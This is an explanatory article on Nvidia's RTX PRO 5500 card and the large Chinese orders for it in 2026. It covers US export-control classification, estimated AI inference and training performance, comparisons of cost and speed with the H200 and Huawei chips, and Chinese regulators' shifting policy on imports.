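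Reuters called the RTX PRO 5500 export-compliant in October, as did other outlets, including Tom's Hardware in the headline *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. Downing also treats the card as one that Chinese companies may buy. A month earlier, a report said that Washington had not stated whether Nvidia could ship the card to China. By then, China's industry ministry, MIIT, had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies to report how many they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026).

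Nvidia could have been free to export the card without any public statement from the U.S. government. The company classifies its own products, and if it concludes that a chip is outside 3A090 and no other control applies, it can ship the chip without asking the government for permission. It does not have to announce its reasoning, and BIS does not publish a list of chips it considers exempt.

An exporter that is unsure can ask BIS for a formal classification. US law generally keeps these requests confidential, so Nvidia could have had an official answer months before the card went on sale without the public knowing. Nvidia has good reason to be careful, because an exporter can be liable even for an honest misclassification, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction.

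The government can also require a licence later, as it did with the H20, even while customers are waiting for their cards. "Export-compliant" is therefore best understood as describing Nvidia's position under current rules, which the government could change at short notice.

### A workstation card for racks

The exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets the card. Nvidia calls it a Workstation Edition but also says it designed the card for rack-mounted workstations, according to 中华网. A rack is the tall metal frame that holds servers in a data centre.

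Rack-mounted workstations are an established product. An engineering company may keep its workstations in a locked server room and let staff use them over the network as they would desktop computers. This keeps noise, heat and confidential designs out of the office. The RTX PRO 5500 has display outputs and video hardware that suit this use, and Nvidia promotes the card for simulation and graphics as well as AI.

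Still, this description brings the card closer to a data-centre product than Nvidia's earlier workstation marketing did. Nvidia recommends the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition for desktop computers with a single GPU. It sells the Server Edition separately and advertises its "AI and visual computing performance for the data center" in the datasheet. HP also lists the Server Edition under data-centre GPUs. The RTX PRO 5500 has the workstation name, but Nvidia intends it for server racks.

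ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent will presumably run the cards in data centres. That alone does not remove the card's exemption, but "marketed" could cover more than a product page. If Nvidia's sales staff presented the card to internet companies as a chip for AI servers, BIS would have evidence that Nvidia was marketing it for data centres.

When Nvidia announced a "fully compliant" RTX PRO card for China in July 2025, it publicly recommended the card for digital simulations of factories and logistics. Chinese internet companies nevertheless tested the RTX 6000D for AI, and Beijing, rather than Washington, told them to stop buying it. That precedent helps Nvidia, but Washington could still object to a later product.

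On the published wording, Nvidia has the better argument if the card's TPP is below 4,800. If BIS disagreed and treated the card as a data-centre chip with a TPP near that limit, Nvidia would need an individual licence. The case-by-case review available for the H200 might not cover the RTX PRO 5500, because it is limited to chips that were on sale in the United States in January 2026, and Nvidia launched the card eight months later. BIS would then apply the presumption of denial to the RTX PRO 5500, even though the H200 is much faster, unless it accepted that earlier GB202 cards met the condition.

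## What the card can do for AI

Buyers ordered the RTX PRO 5500 with its specifications but no test results. Its performance was still unproven in October 2026, according to 雷峰网's *喊出300万张订单，英伟达RTX PRO 5500为何遭到提前疯抢？*, which is based on anonymous interviews with Chinese server sellers and firms that rent out computing power. The article estimates that the RTX PRO 5500 is about twice as fast as the RTX 6000D. The interviewees put the RTX 6000D's AI speed at 30 to 40 percent of the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition's.

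By these figures, the RTX PRO 5500 has 60 to 80 percent of the RTX PRO 6000's speed. A card at the export limit for workstations would have 60 percent, because the limit is a TPP of 4,800 and the RTX PRO 6000 has a TPP of 8,000. The sellers' figures are compatible with the guess that Nvidia slowed the tensor cores to stay under the limit, but they don't confirm it. If Nvidia did, the card performs just under 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and just under 1,200 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The estimates in the rest of this section are based on those speeds.

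### The two phases of inference

A language model first processes the user's prompt, a phase called prefill. For each token, the chip does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. It has the whole prompt from the start, so it can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. The chip therefore spends almost all of its time calculating, and its arithmetic speed determines how long the user waits for the first word.

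The model then writes its answer, a phase called decode. The chip has to read the weights again for every token, so its arithmetic units mostly wait for data. For a single user, the upper limit is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

The RTX PRO 5500 would process a long prompt about twice as fast as an H20 but generate the answer at about a third of the H20's speed. An operator that owns both could process prompts on the RTX PRO 5500 and generate answers on the H20, since software can pass the results of the first step from one machine to another. Prompt processing matters more than it used to, because AI agents that work on software often read many pages of code to write a few lines.

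### A 70-billion-parameter model on one card

Parameters is another word for weights. A model with 70 billion of them takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for this card. Developers often shorten the weights to 4 bits, at a small cost in accuracy, and the model then takes up

70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 gigabytes.

The upper limits for one user are:

- RTX PRO 5500: 1,398 ÷ 35 ≈ 40 tokens per second
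- H200: 4,800 ÷ 35 ≈ 137 tokens per second

The card can generate about 30 English words (40 tokens) a second, which is much faster than people read. The H200's greater speed is more noticeable with models that reason at length before they answer. If a model generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, the user waits about two minutes with the RTX PRO 5500, compared with 36 seconds with the H200.

Real systems don't reach these limits. Pulsed Media's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell)*, a page by a hosting company, gives 34 tokens per second for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on an RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition. The model file is about 42 gigabytes because its 4-bit format keeps some weights at higher precision. The card's memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second would limit it to about 42 tokens per second, so the test reached about four fifths of the limit. Scaled to the RTX PRO 5500's lower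 bandwidth, the result would be about 27 tokens per second.

The page also shows why a model should fit in the card's memory. Even at roughly 2 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B is slightly too large for the card's 96 gigabytes. It produced only 2.68 tokens per second, presumably because part of it sat in the computer's much slower main memory.

### Many users at once

Operators use the otherwise idle arithmetic units by serving a batch of users with each reading of the weights. In the 25 milliseconds that the RTX PRO 5500 needs to read 35 gigabytes, its tensor cores could process about 107 tokens. Up to about that many users, each additional user increases output with almost no extra time for arithmetic. The number for the H200 is nearly the same, 103, because the RTX PRO 5500 has about 30 percent of both the H200's arithmetic speed and its bandwidth.

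Memory usually runs out sooner. For each conversation, the model keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In Llama 3 70B, this cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 2.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The chip also has to read each user's cache for every new token, which uses bandwidth.

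The table gives theoretical limits for the 35-gigabyte model, with 8-bit arithmetic for the prompt.

| | RTX PRO 5500 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read an 8,000-token prompt | 1.9 s | 0.6 s |
| Writing speed for one user | 40 tokens/s | 137 tokens/s |
| Memory left after loading the weights | 49 GB | 106 GB |
| Conversations of 8,000 tokens that fit | 18 | 40 |
| Writing speed for all of them together | About 300 tokens/s | About 1,370 tokens/s |

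With a full batch of long conversations, the H200's lead grows from 3.4 times to 4.5 times, because its larger memory holds more conversations. Storing the cache at 8 bits would let each chip serve about twice as many. The RTX PRO 5500 could also halve the time it takes to process the prompt by doing its arithmetic in 4-bit numbers, which the older H200 doesn't support.

The cost per token depends heavily on how many requests are batched together. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) calculates it from the hourly price of a chip, the number of chips and the time they take to produce a million tokens. With an H100 at $5.50 an hour, the cost varied greatly with the number of simultaneous requests. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a GeForce RTX 5090 running a 4-bit model produced 889 tokens per second with 16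 simultaneous requests and 1,683 with 64. The cost per token fell by almost half, while each user's share dropped from about 56 tokens per second to 26.

Batching saves electricity too. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured four language models on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre accelerator, and found that energy per token fell as the batch grew. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have enough traffic to keep their batches full for much of the day, which a small company with its own server usually can't do.

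### A mixture-of-experts model on eight cards

Many of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts. Most of the weights are in separate blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. An operator has to keep all 397 billion in memory because the next token may use different experts.

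Eight RTX PRO 5500s in one server have 672 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen 3.5 takes up 794 gigabytes and doesn't fit. At 8 bits it takes up 397 gigabytes and leaves 275. If software and temporary results use 5 gigabytes on each card, 235 gigabytes remain for the model's cache. That would hold almost 90 conversations of 8,000 tokens if the cache were as large per token as Llama 3 70B's. With Qwen 3.5 the server can hold many more, because most of the model's layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of a record for every token.

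At 4 bits the weights shrink to about 199 gigabytes and fit on four cards. A trillion-parameter model would take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on eight cards, but at 8 bits it would be too large for them.

The design suits slow memory when there is a single user, because the cards read only about 17 gigabytes per token at 8 bits, less than half as much as for the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The limit would be 1,398 ÷ 17 ≈ 82 tokens per second if the cards took turns, and about 660 if all eight could split the work on each token perfectly.

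This advantage shrinks in large batches. Different users' tokens need different experts, so with dozens of users the cards end up reading most of the model at every step. The operator then needs a very large batch to spread that reading over enough tokens, and workstation cards rented out eight at a time don't have the memory or the fast connections to handle one.

### Splitting a model across cards

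Tensor parallelism, one of two common ways to divide a model among chips, gives every chip a slice of every layer. The chips work on each token together, which is faster, but they have to combine their results about twice per layer before they can continue. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each step requires about 160 exchanges.

On eight RTX PRO 5500s, these exchanges would take longer than the calculation. For an 8,000-token prompt, each card has to send about 229 megabytes per exchange with the usual method. The PCIe slot carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, and the H200's NVLink carries 450. If all parts ran at their rated speeds, reading the prompt would take:

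| | Eight RTX PRO 5500s | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.23 s | 0.07 s |
| Exchanges | 0.57 s | 0.08 s |
| Total | 0.80 s | 0.15 s |

The H200s' lead grows from about 3.3 times on one chip to more than 5 times on eight. Good software can run some of the exchanges between chips at the same time as the arithmetic, which would narrow the gap.

In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next card. The cards exchange little data, so PCIe is fast enough. However, each token has to pass through all the cards in turn, so adding cards doesn't make a user's answer appear any faster. The operator also needs several batches in progress at once to keep every card busy.

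Splitting a model across chips is inefficient even when the connections between them are fast. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) tested tensor parallelism on servers with B200 and B300 accelerators. Using eight chips instead of one raised the total output of Llama 3 8B by only 12 to 30 percent, and of Llama 3 70B by up to 2.5 times. The paper recommends running a separate copy of a small model on each chip when the goal is to serve as many users as possible.

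*Inference economics of language models* (2025) reaches a similar result by calculation. It estimates that Llama 3 70B at 8 bits can generate at most 152 tokens per second on H100s, using 24 of them. A single H100 has enough memory bandwidth for about 48 tokens per second, so 24 times the hardware makes the model about three times as fast. Communication delays between the chips are a large part of the reason.

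Adding a second card over PCIe can reduce output. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* reports that two RTX 5090s produced 1,176 tokens per second with 32 simultaneous requests, while one produced 1,304. With 64 requests, the pair was 11 percent slower. But two of the much weaker RTX 5060 Ti were 24 to 33 percent faster than one, perhaps because a single card had too little memory for so many requests.

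The RTX PRO 5500's 84 gigabytes of memory are valuable because a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on one card. An operator can therefore run a separate copy on each card and avoid exchanging data between cards. An RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes, so the model has to be split across two.

### Measured results for similar cards

The RTX PRO 6000 is the closest relative of the RTX PRO 5500 with published comparisons against data-centre accelerators. Trifonov (2025) tested it for CloudRift, a GPU rental company, in *RTX PRO 6000 vs H100, H200, and L40S*. On models that ran on a single chip, it beat the H100, at a 28 percent lower cost per token. When eight chips shared a model through tensor parallelism, the H100 and H200 were three to four times as fast as the RTX PRO 6000 because they had NVLink.

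CloudRift's *GPU Benchmarks for LLM Inference* gives more detailed figures for single cards. The tests ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for programming, with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. They were designed to maximize output with many simultaneous requests, according to CloudRift's *RTX 4090 vs RTX 5090 vs RTX PRO 6000*.

| Card | Tokens per second | Rental price per hour | Cost per million tokens |
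|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2,259 | $0.39 | $0.048 |
| RTX 5090 | 4,570 | $0.65 | $0.040 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 8,425 | $1.20 | $0.040 |

The RTX PRO 6000 produced 1.8 times as much output as the RTX 5090. It has only 11 percent more SMs and its memory is no faster, but it has three times as much memory, so it can serve more users at once. The RTX PRO 5500 would get most of this benefit.

These results allow a rough estimate of the RTX PRO 5500's performance and cost. The card has at most 60 percent of the RTX PRO 6000's arithmetic speed if Nvidia slowed it to the export limit. Its bandwidth is 78 percent of what Nvidia lists for the Workstation Edition, or 88 percent of the 1,597 gigabytes per second listed in Nvidia's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*. It would therefore produce about 5,000 to 7,400 tokens per second in the Qwen test. If it rented for the same price as the RTX PRO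 6000, its cost per token on small models would be between 18 percent lower and 20 percent higher than the H100's.

Rental prices vary so much that dollar costs from one test don't carry over to another. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) tested one RTX PRO 6000 on an Amazon cloud server that cost $3.363 an hour, almost three times CloudRift's price. It compared this with a $1.861-an-hour server that had an L40S, an older Nvidia data-centre card. The RTX PRO 6000 was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast with 1 to 100 simultaneous requests, so each request cost 1 to 15 percent less despite the higher hourly price.

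The results are much less favourable for large models. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* compares the RTX PRO 6000 with the GB300 NVL72, a rack in which NVLink joins 72 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell accelerators. It compares them at three writing speeds per user, using the cost of owning the hardware.

| Speed per user | GB300 NVL72, cost per million tokens | Simultaneous requests | RTX PRO 6000, cost per million tokens | Simultaneous requests |
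|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | $0.017 | About 2,983 | $0.194 | About 10 |
| Middle | $0.018 | About 1,205 | $0.250 | About 4 |
| Fastest | $0.021 | About 1,088 | $0.365 | About 2 |

The workstation cards cost 11 times as much per token at the slowest speed and 17 times as much at the fastest. They could serve only a handful of users at these speeds, so each reading of the weights produced few tokens.

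Chinese companies can't buy the GB300, so a comparison with the H200 would be more useful to them. SemiAnalysis puts the H200's cost for this model at $0.67 per million tokens at 65 tokens per second per user, and $0.96 at 105. It has no results for the RTX PRO 6000 at either speed. The RTX PRO 6000's cost of $0.194 comes from a different workload, so it doesn't show that the card is cheaper to run than the H200.

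### Why training is harder

Training depends on the connections between chips even more than inference does. Developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different portion of the text. At each step, every group computes a correction for each weight, and the groups must average their corrections before the next step can begin. The amount of data they exchange depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each chip processed.

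Two hypothetical training runs use RTX PRO 5500s in servers that each have eight cards and one network connection carrying 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Each training step covers four million tokens. The cards run at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, which is typical of large runs.

| | 7 billion parameters, 1,000 cards | 70 billion parameters, 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
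| Tokens per card in each step | 4,000 | 400 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Data each server sends | 28 GB | 280 GB |
| Time to send it | 0.6 s | 5.6 s |

The smaller run can send most of its data while the cards are still calculating, so it loses little time. In the larger run, the cards would wait for the network about three quarters of the time. More network connections would shorten the wait but add to the cost. Larger steps or less frequent averaging would also help, but can make the model learn less from the same text.

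Memory makes the larger run harder still. Training takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software stores each weight along with its corrections and a running history of them. For 70 billion weights, that comes to 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 cards for each copy of the model. Those cards must also exchange results within every layer, as they do in inference.

One part of training suits the cards better. To teach a model to solve problems, developers have it write many attempts and then reward the good ones. Writing the attempts is inference, and separate servers can do it with little communication between them. A company could use RTX PRO 5500s for this and save its few data-centre accelerators for updating the weights.

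### The report of 2 December

Liu's *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*, published on 2 December 2026 by the technology news site The Information, reports that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had recently found a way to train AI models on Nvidia's desktop chips by linking large numbers of them. It cites three people with direct knowledge. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the report, says the companies learned from early tests that they could use linked RTX PRO 5500s to pretrain small models.

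This is plausible because slow connections do the least harm with small models. It is less clear how the companies tested the card at scale. Early samples were due only in December, though one of 雷峰网's interviewees expected the leading server makers to get theirs in November. The companies can hardly have had thousands of RTX PRO 5500s by then. They may have linked a smaller number, or drawn on experience with similar cards such as the RTX 6000D. 정 doesn't give the number of cards, the model size or the training time.

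Weimob's planned purchase gives an idea of what a medium-sized cluster could do, although The News International doesn't mention pretraining among the company's plans. At 40 percent of their top speed, 5,000 cards would perform about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need

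6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ operations,

or about 12 days on this cluster. A model with 70 billion parameters would take at least four months with the same text, and much longer if the cards spent most of their time waiting for the network.

정 adds that the workaround uses more power and costs more to run, but gives no figures. Going by the specifications, matching the 16-bit arithmetic speed of 1,000 H200s would take about 3,300 RTX PRO 5500s. At their full power of 600 watts each, the cards would draw 2 megawatts, against 0.7 megawatts for the H200s, not counting the extra servers, network equipment and cooling. The real difference could be smaller if the slowed tensor cores keep the cards below full power during training, or larger if the cards use power while they wait for data.

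## Why the three companies ordered the card

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered the RTX PRO 5500 because in autumn 2026 they could not get enough computing power for AI from any of their other sources, most of which were better. The H200 is more than three times as fast as the RTX PRO 5500. Data centres in Southeast Asia rented out Nvidia's newest accelerators, and the Chinese technology company Huawei sold AI systems with much faster connections between chips.

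### The H200

Chinese technology companies wanted the H200 as soon as Washington agreed to its sale. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that these companies had ordered more than two million for 2026, at about $27,000 each. Chinese chips still could not match the H200, and Nvidia's software made it especially useful for training, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story.

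By May 2026 the three companies were among the buyers with US licences. Each could reportedly buy up to 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites the Financial Times for a higher limit of 100,000 per company.

By July the United States had licensed more buyers of Nvidia's H200, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

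The obstacle was in Beijing, where every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. In August the Financial Times reported the first sizable deliveries, roughly 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the companies had to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. Regulators directed buyers to Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware notes that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips.

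Ten thousand chips are 13 percent of an allowance of 75,000. Based on the specifications, those 10,000 chips can do about as much work as 34,000 RTX PRO 5500s. The three companies had ordered an average of about a million RTX PRO 5500s each.

Most of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong probably still belonged to Nvidia or its partners, because Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in its latest quarter equals only about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each. AsiaOne reports that Kress did not say in November why these shipments had stopped or whether they would resume, and that Nvidia left them out of its sales forecast. The companies could not have known this when they ordered the RTX PRO 5500, but they had already waited most of a year for H200s.

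### Chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. It can set up a subsidiary abroad to buy them, or rent them from a foreign cloud company and use them over the internet.

The US government first acted against purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy servers with Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators through subsidiaries in most countries outside China, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). US rules already required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, but after the administration revised its export rules in May 2025, officials did not consistently check buyers' parent companies. In June 2026 the government issued guidance to close this gap, though many of the chips may already have reached Chinese owners.

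Renting was still legal, so a Malaysian cloud company could buy B300s, keep them in its own building and let a Chinese customer train a model on them. Chinese AI developers came to rely on such arrangements for their most advanced models, according to the Reuters story *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, warned that without rented capacity abroad, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

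Rented chips abroad are less suitable for inference, the work the companies had in mind for the RTX PRO 5500. A training run can continue for weeks in another country because no user is waiting for it, but a chatbot has to answer immediately, and sending each request to a distant data centre adds a delay. China also restricts the transfer of its citizens' personal data abroad. Even a company with plenty of rented B300s would therefore want chips in China for inference.

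In early November Nvidia made it harder for Chinese companies to rent its chips. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the threshold as a share of revenue. The difference could matter, since a provider may charge Chinese customers more for the same chips.

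Nvidia's sales teams and regional offices told customers about the demand only orally, and it applied worldwide, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). It covered only future contracts, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *媒體：英偉達要求數據中心客戶減少對華業務* (2026), a summary of the same Financial Times story. A provider that had rented almost everything to Chinese companies would have to find other customers for about half its business. One company in Singapore said there were too few non-Chinese customers outside the United States and strict enforcement would hurt it.

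Later that month BIS restricted remote access directly. Neither measure can have prompted the order, which Reuters had already reported on 20 October, but the companies may have expected such measures. ByteDance had previously stockpiled Nvidia chips because it feared a sudden cut-off, and the June guidance had shown that Washington was paying attention to Chinese use of chips abroad.

### Chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers

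All three companies already used Chinese chips. In 2026 Huawei was Tencent's largest domestic supplier, and ByteDance bought from Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, according to AsiaOne. Alibaba has its own chip unit, T-Head.

On paper, Huawei's chips compare well with the RTX PRO 5500. The Ascend 910C, which Huawei began shipping in quantity in 2025, performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It has 128 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes per second. The RTX PRO 5500 performs at most 300 trillion such operations per second if it meets the workstation limit, and its memory is less than half as fast.

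Huawei also sells the 910C in a system called the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of the chips with optical links. The links make it much better than a server of workstation cards for very large models, which need chips to exchange data constantly. But the system draws about 560 kilowatts, or nearly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, compared with 0.6 for an RTX PRO 5500, not counting the rest of its server.

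The newer Ascend 950PR is closer to the RTX PRO 5500 in purpose. Huawei intended it for recommendation systems and for processing prompts, which is what the RTX PRO 5500 does best. When Huawei announced the chip in September 2025, its planned specifications were 128 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second and 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, all higher than the RTX PRO 5500's.

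Nvidia's main advantage is software. Developers have written programs for its chips with its CUDA programming platform for almost twenty years. Huawei has an equivalent called CANN, but a company that moves a model to it has to replace the code it tuned for Nvidia's chips and then find the errors this introduces. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025 but ran into persistent technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept using Huawei's for inference.

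Inference is easier to move than training because the software only has to run a finished model. A large company can also assign a team of engineers to the few models that handle most of its traffic. The RTX PRO 5500 runs CUDA, which saves much of that work, but some programs tuned for the B300 still need changes because they use instructions that Nvidia's workstation chips don't have.

The greater problem was that Chinese manufacturers could not make enough chips. According to 정, Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company was limiting foreign sales because it was struggling to meet demand at home. US rules keep Huawei from using TSMC, so it depends on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and has had difficulty expanding output.

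Some smaller Chinese designers had been able to use TSMC, but that became harder in November 2026. AsiaOne reports that after the new US rule, TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders and steered the designers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old and far too outdated for a competitive AI chip.

### What the companies would get for their money

The RTX PRO 5500 was expensive for what it could do. The table shows each chip's speed for 16-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth, both divided by its price.

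| Chip | Price | Trillion operations/s per $1,000 | Bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | $11,400 | At most 26 | 123 |
| H200 with a US licence | About $27,000 | 37 | 178 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About $21,400 | 36 | 150 |
| Smuggled H200 | More than $110,000 | Less than 9 | Less than 44 |

The Huawei figure is a share of the CloudMatrix 384's reported price of about $8.2 million, so it includes the links and the rest of the system. The smuggled H200's price includes an eighth of a server. The prices of the licensed H200 and the RTX PRO 5500 are for the chip or card alone, which makes the RTX PRO 5500 look better against Huawei than it should. The licensed H200 would remain ahead of the RTX PRO 5500 even with a 25 percent tariff.

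A company that could buy any chip would therefore have had little reason to choose the RTX PRO 5500 for a data centre. The card became attractive because the better-value chips were so hard to get. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China. That was around three times its price a year earlier, one person told Reuters, according to AsiaOne.

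B300s had an even larger markup. In October a set that cost about $600,000 on the international market sold for about $2.8 million in China, Sputnik reports. The $600,000 figure is closer to the price of one server with eight chips, although press accounts call the set a rack.

A company could buy almost 80 RTX PRO 5500s for the price of one smuggled H200 server. Together, the cards would have about three times the server's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. That makes them good value for running models that fit on one card, although the company would also have to pay for servers to put them in.

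### Why the companies had shunned the RTX 6000D

Nvidia had offered Chinese companies the very similar RTX 6000D in 2025, but most large buyers did not want it. That September, Reuters reported that the card cost about 50,000 yuan, then about $7,000, and that some of the largest technology companies had decided not to order it.

The companies thought the RTX 6000D was too expensive for its performance, according to Kwon. Reuters' sources had tested samples and found it slower than the GeForce RTX 5090. Washington did not allow exports of the RTX 5090 to China, but traders there sold it for less than half the price of an RTX 6000D. The RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory are a serious disadvantage for large models, but a company with smaller models could get more speed for less money.

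Two of Reuters' sources said the companies also hoped to buy something better, according to Stan's account of the October 2026 report. That hope was reasonable in the summer of 2025. The Trump administration had just promised licences for the H20, whose memory is much faster than the RTX 6000D's, and Nvidia was working on a Blackwell accelerator for China called the B30A. A company that spent its budget on RTX 6000Ds might have regretted it a few months later.

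A year later that calculation had changed. Washington had not approved the B30A, and although it had approved the much faster H200, Beijing let in only small numbers. Meanwhile, the companies' need for computing power had grown quickly. ByteDance said its Doubao models processed more than 16 trillion tokens a day in May 2025 and more than 50 trillion in December.

The RTX 6000D became scarce. Kwon reports that Nvidia discontinued it and that its price in China doubled. If the price started at 50,000 yuan, it rose to about 100,000 yuan, or roughly $15,000. That would make the RTX PRO 5500 about a quarter cheaper than the RTX 6000D, which the companies had refused at its original price.

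Estimates differ on how much better the new card is. Kwon describes its performance as similar to the RTX 6000D's, while the server sellers who spoke to 雷峰网 expected it to be about twice as fast. A price increase from $7,000 to $11,400 would be fair for a card that is twice as fast. If the two cards perform similarly, the companies agreed to pay 63 percent more for little improvement, which would suggest they were very short of chips.

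Buyers may have returned to export-compliant chips well before October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* relays a claim that Chinese AI companies bought a million such chips in one year to cover the gap in computing power. If many of these were RTX 6000Ds, that card recovered from its slow start and sold well, and the rush for the RTX PRO 5500 was less sudden than the size of the order suggests.

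### What Beijing allowed

Chinese regulators also contributed to the RTX 6000D's failure. On 31 July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20 that might let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied that its chips contained a "backdoor". The regulator later discouraged purchases of the H20.

In September 2025 the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX 6000D and cancel their orders, according to the Financial Times. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards and had begun testing them with server makers. So there was some demand, though it was weak, and the companies' own doubts only partly explain why it did not lead to sales.

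The regulators' other reason, besides security, was their conclusion that Chinese chips were as good as or better than the ones Nvidia could sell in China. They reached it after asking Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and the search company Baidu to compare their chips with Nvidia's, the Financial Times reported. If they were right, buying an RTX 6000D took an order away from a Chinese manufacturer and gave the buyer nothing it could not get at home. The conclusion was plausible for the specifications of single chips, but it did not account for how many chips the Chinese manufacturers could deliver.

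Beijing's handling of the H200 was less consistent:

- In January 2026 Chinese customs officers told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary, Reuters reported. Later that month Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand.
- In May Nvidia had still not delivered any.
- In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited quantities to train models, according to a report by The Information that AsiaOne cites. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.
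- In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first 10,000 or so each.
- In November large imports still lacked approval.

Under the July policy, officials were prepared to admit some H200s for training because Chinese chips and software were weakest there. For inference, they wanted companies to use Chinese processors first. This would give Huawei and its competitors a large and growing market while the leading AI developers kept the tools they needed most.

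The RTX PRO 5500 did not fit this policy, because the three companies wanted it mainly for inference, which officials had meant to leave to Chinese chips. But when China's industry ministry, MIIT, collected the companies' purchase plans in September 2026, it signalled that it would approve them.

The shortage is the most likely explanation for the change. Chinese companies needed more computing power for inference than domestic suppliers could provide, and buying Nvidia cards takes little business from manufacturers that have already sold everything they can make. The RTX PRO 5500 may also have worried Beijing less than the H200 because it is poor at training large models, so China's most advanced AI work would not come to depend on it. The ministry has not published its reasons. The two regulators may also have disagreed, since the CAC is responsible for data and network security and MIIT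 for industry, including companies that need chips.

Smaller buyers seem to have taken the signal seriously. Tansun and Weimob both announced plans to buy the card, which a listed company would be unlikely to do if it expected its government to object.

But Beijing could easily withdraw the signal. It could still hold up the cards at customs, as it did with the H200, or limit how many each company can buy. MIIT's request for purchase plans gave it the information to do so.

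### The budget shift in December

On 2 December 2026 Reuters, citing four unnamed people, reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers because of new US restrictions on renting capacity abroad. AsiaOne carries the report.

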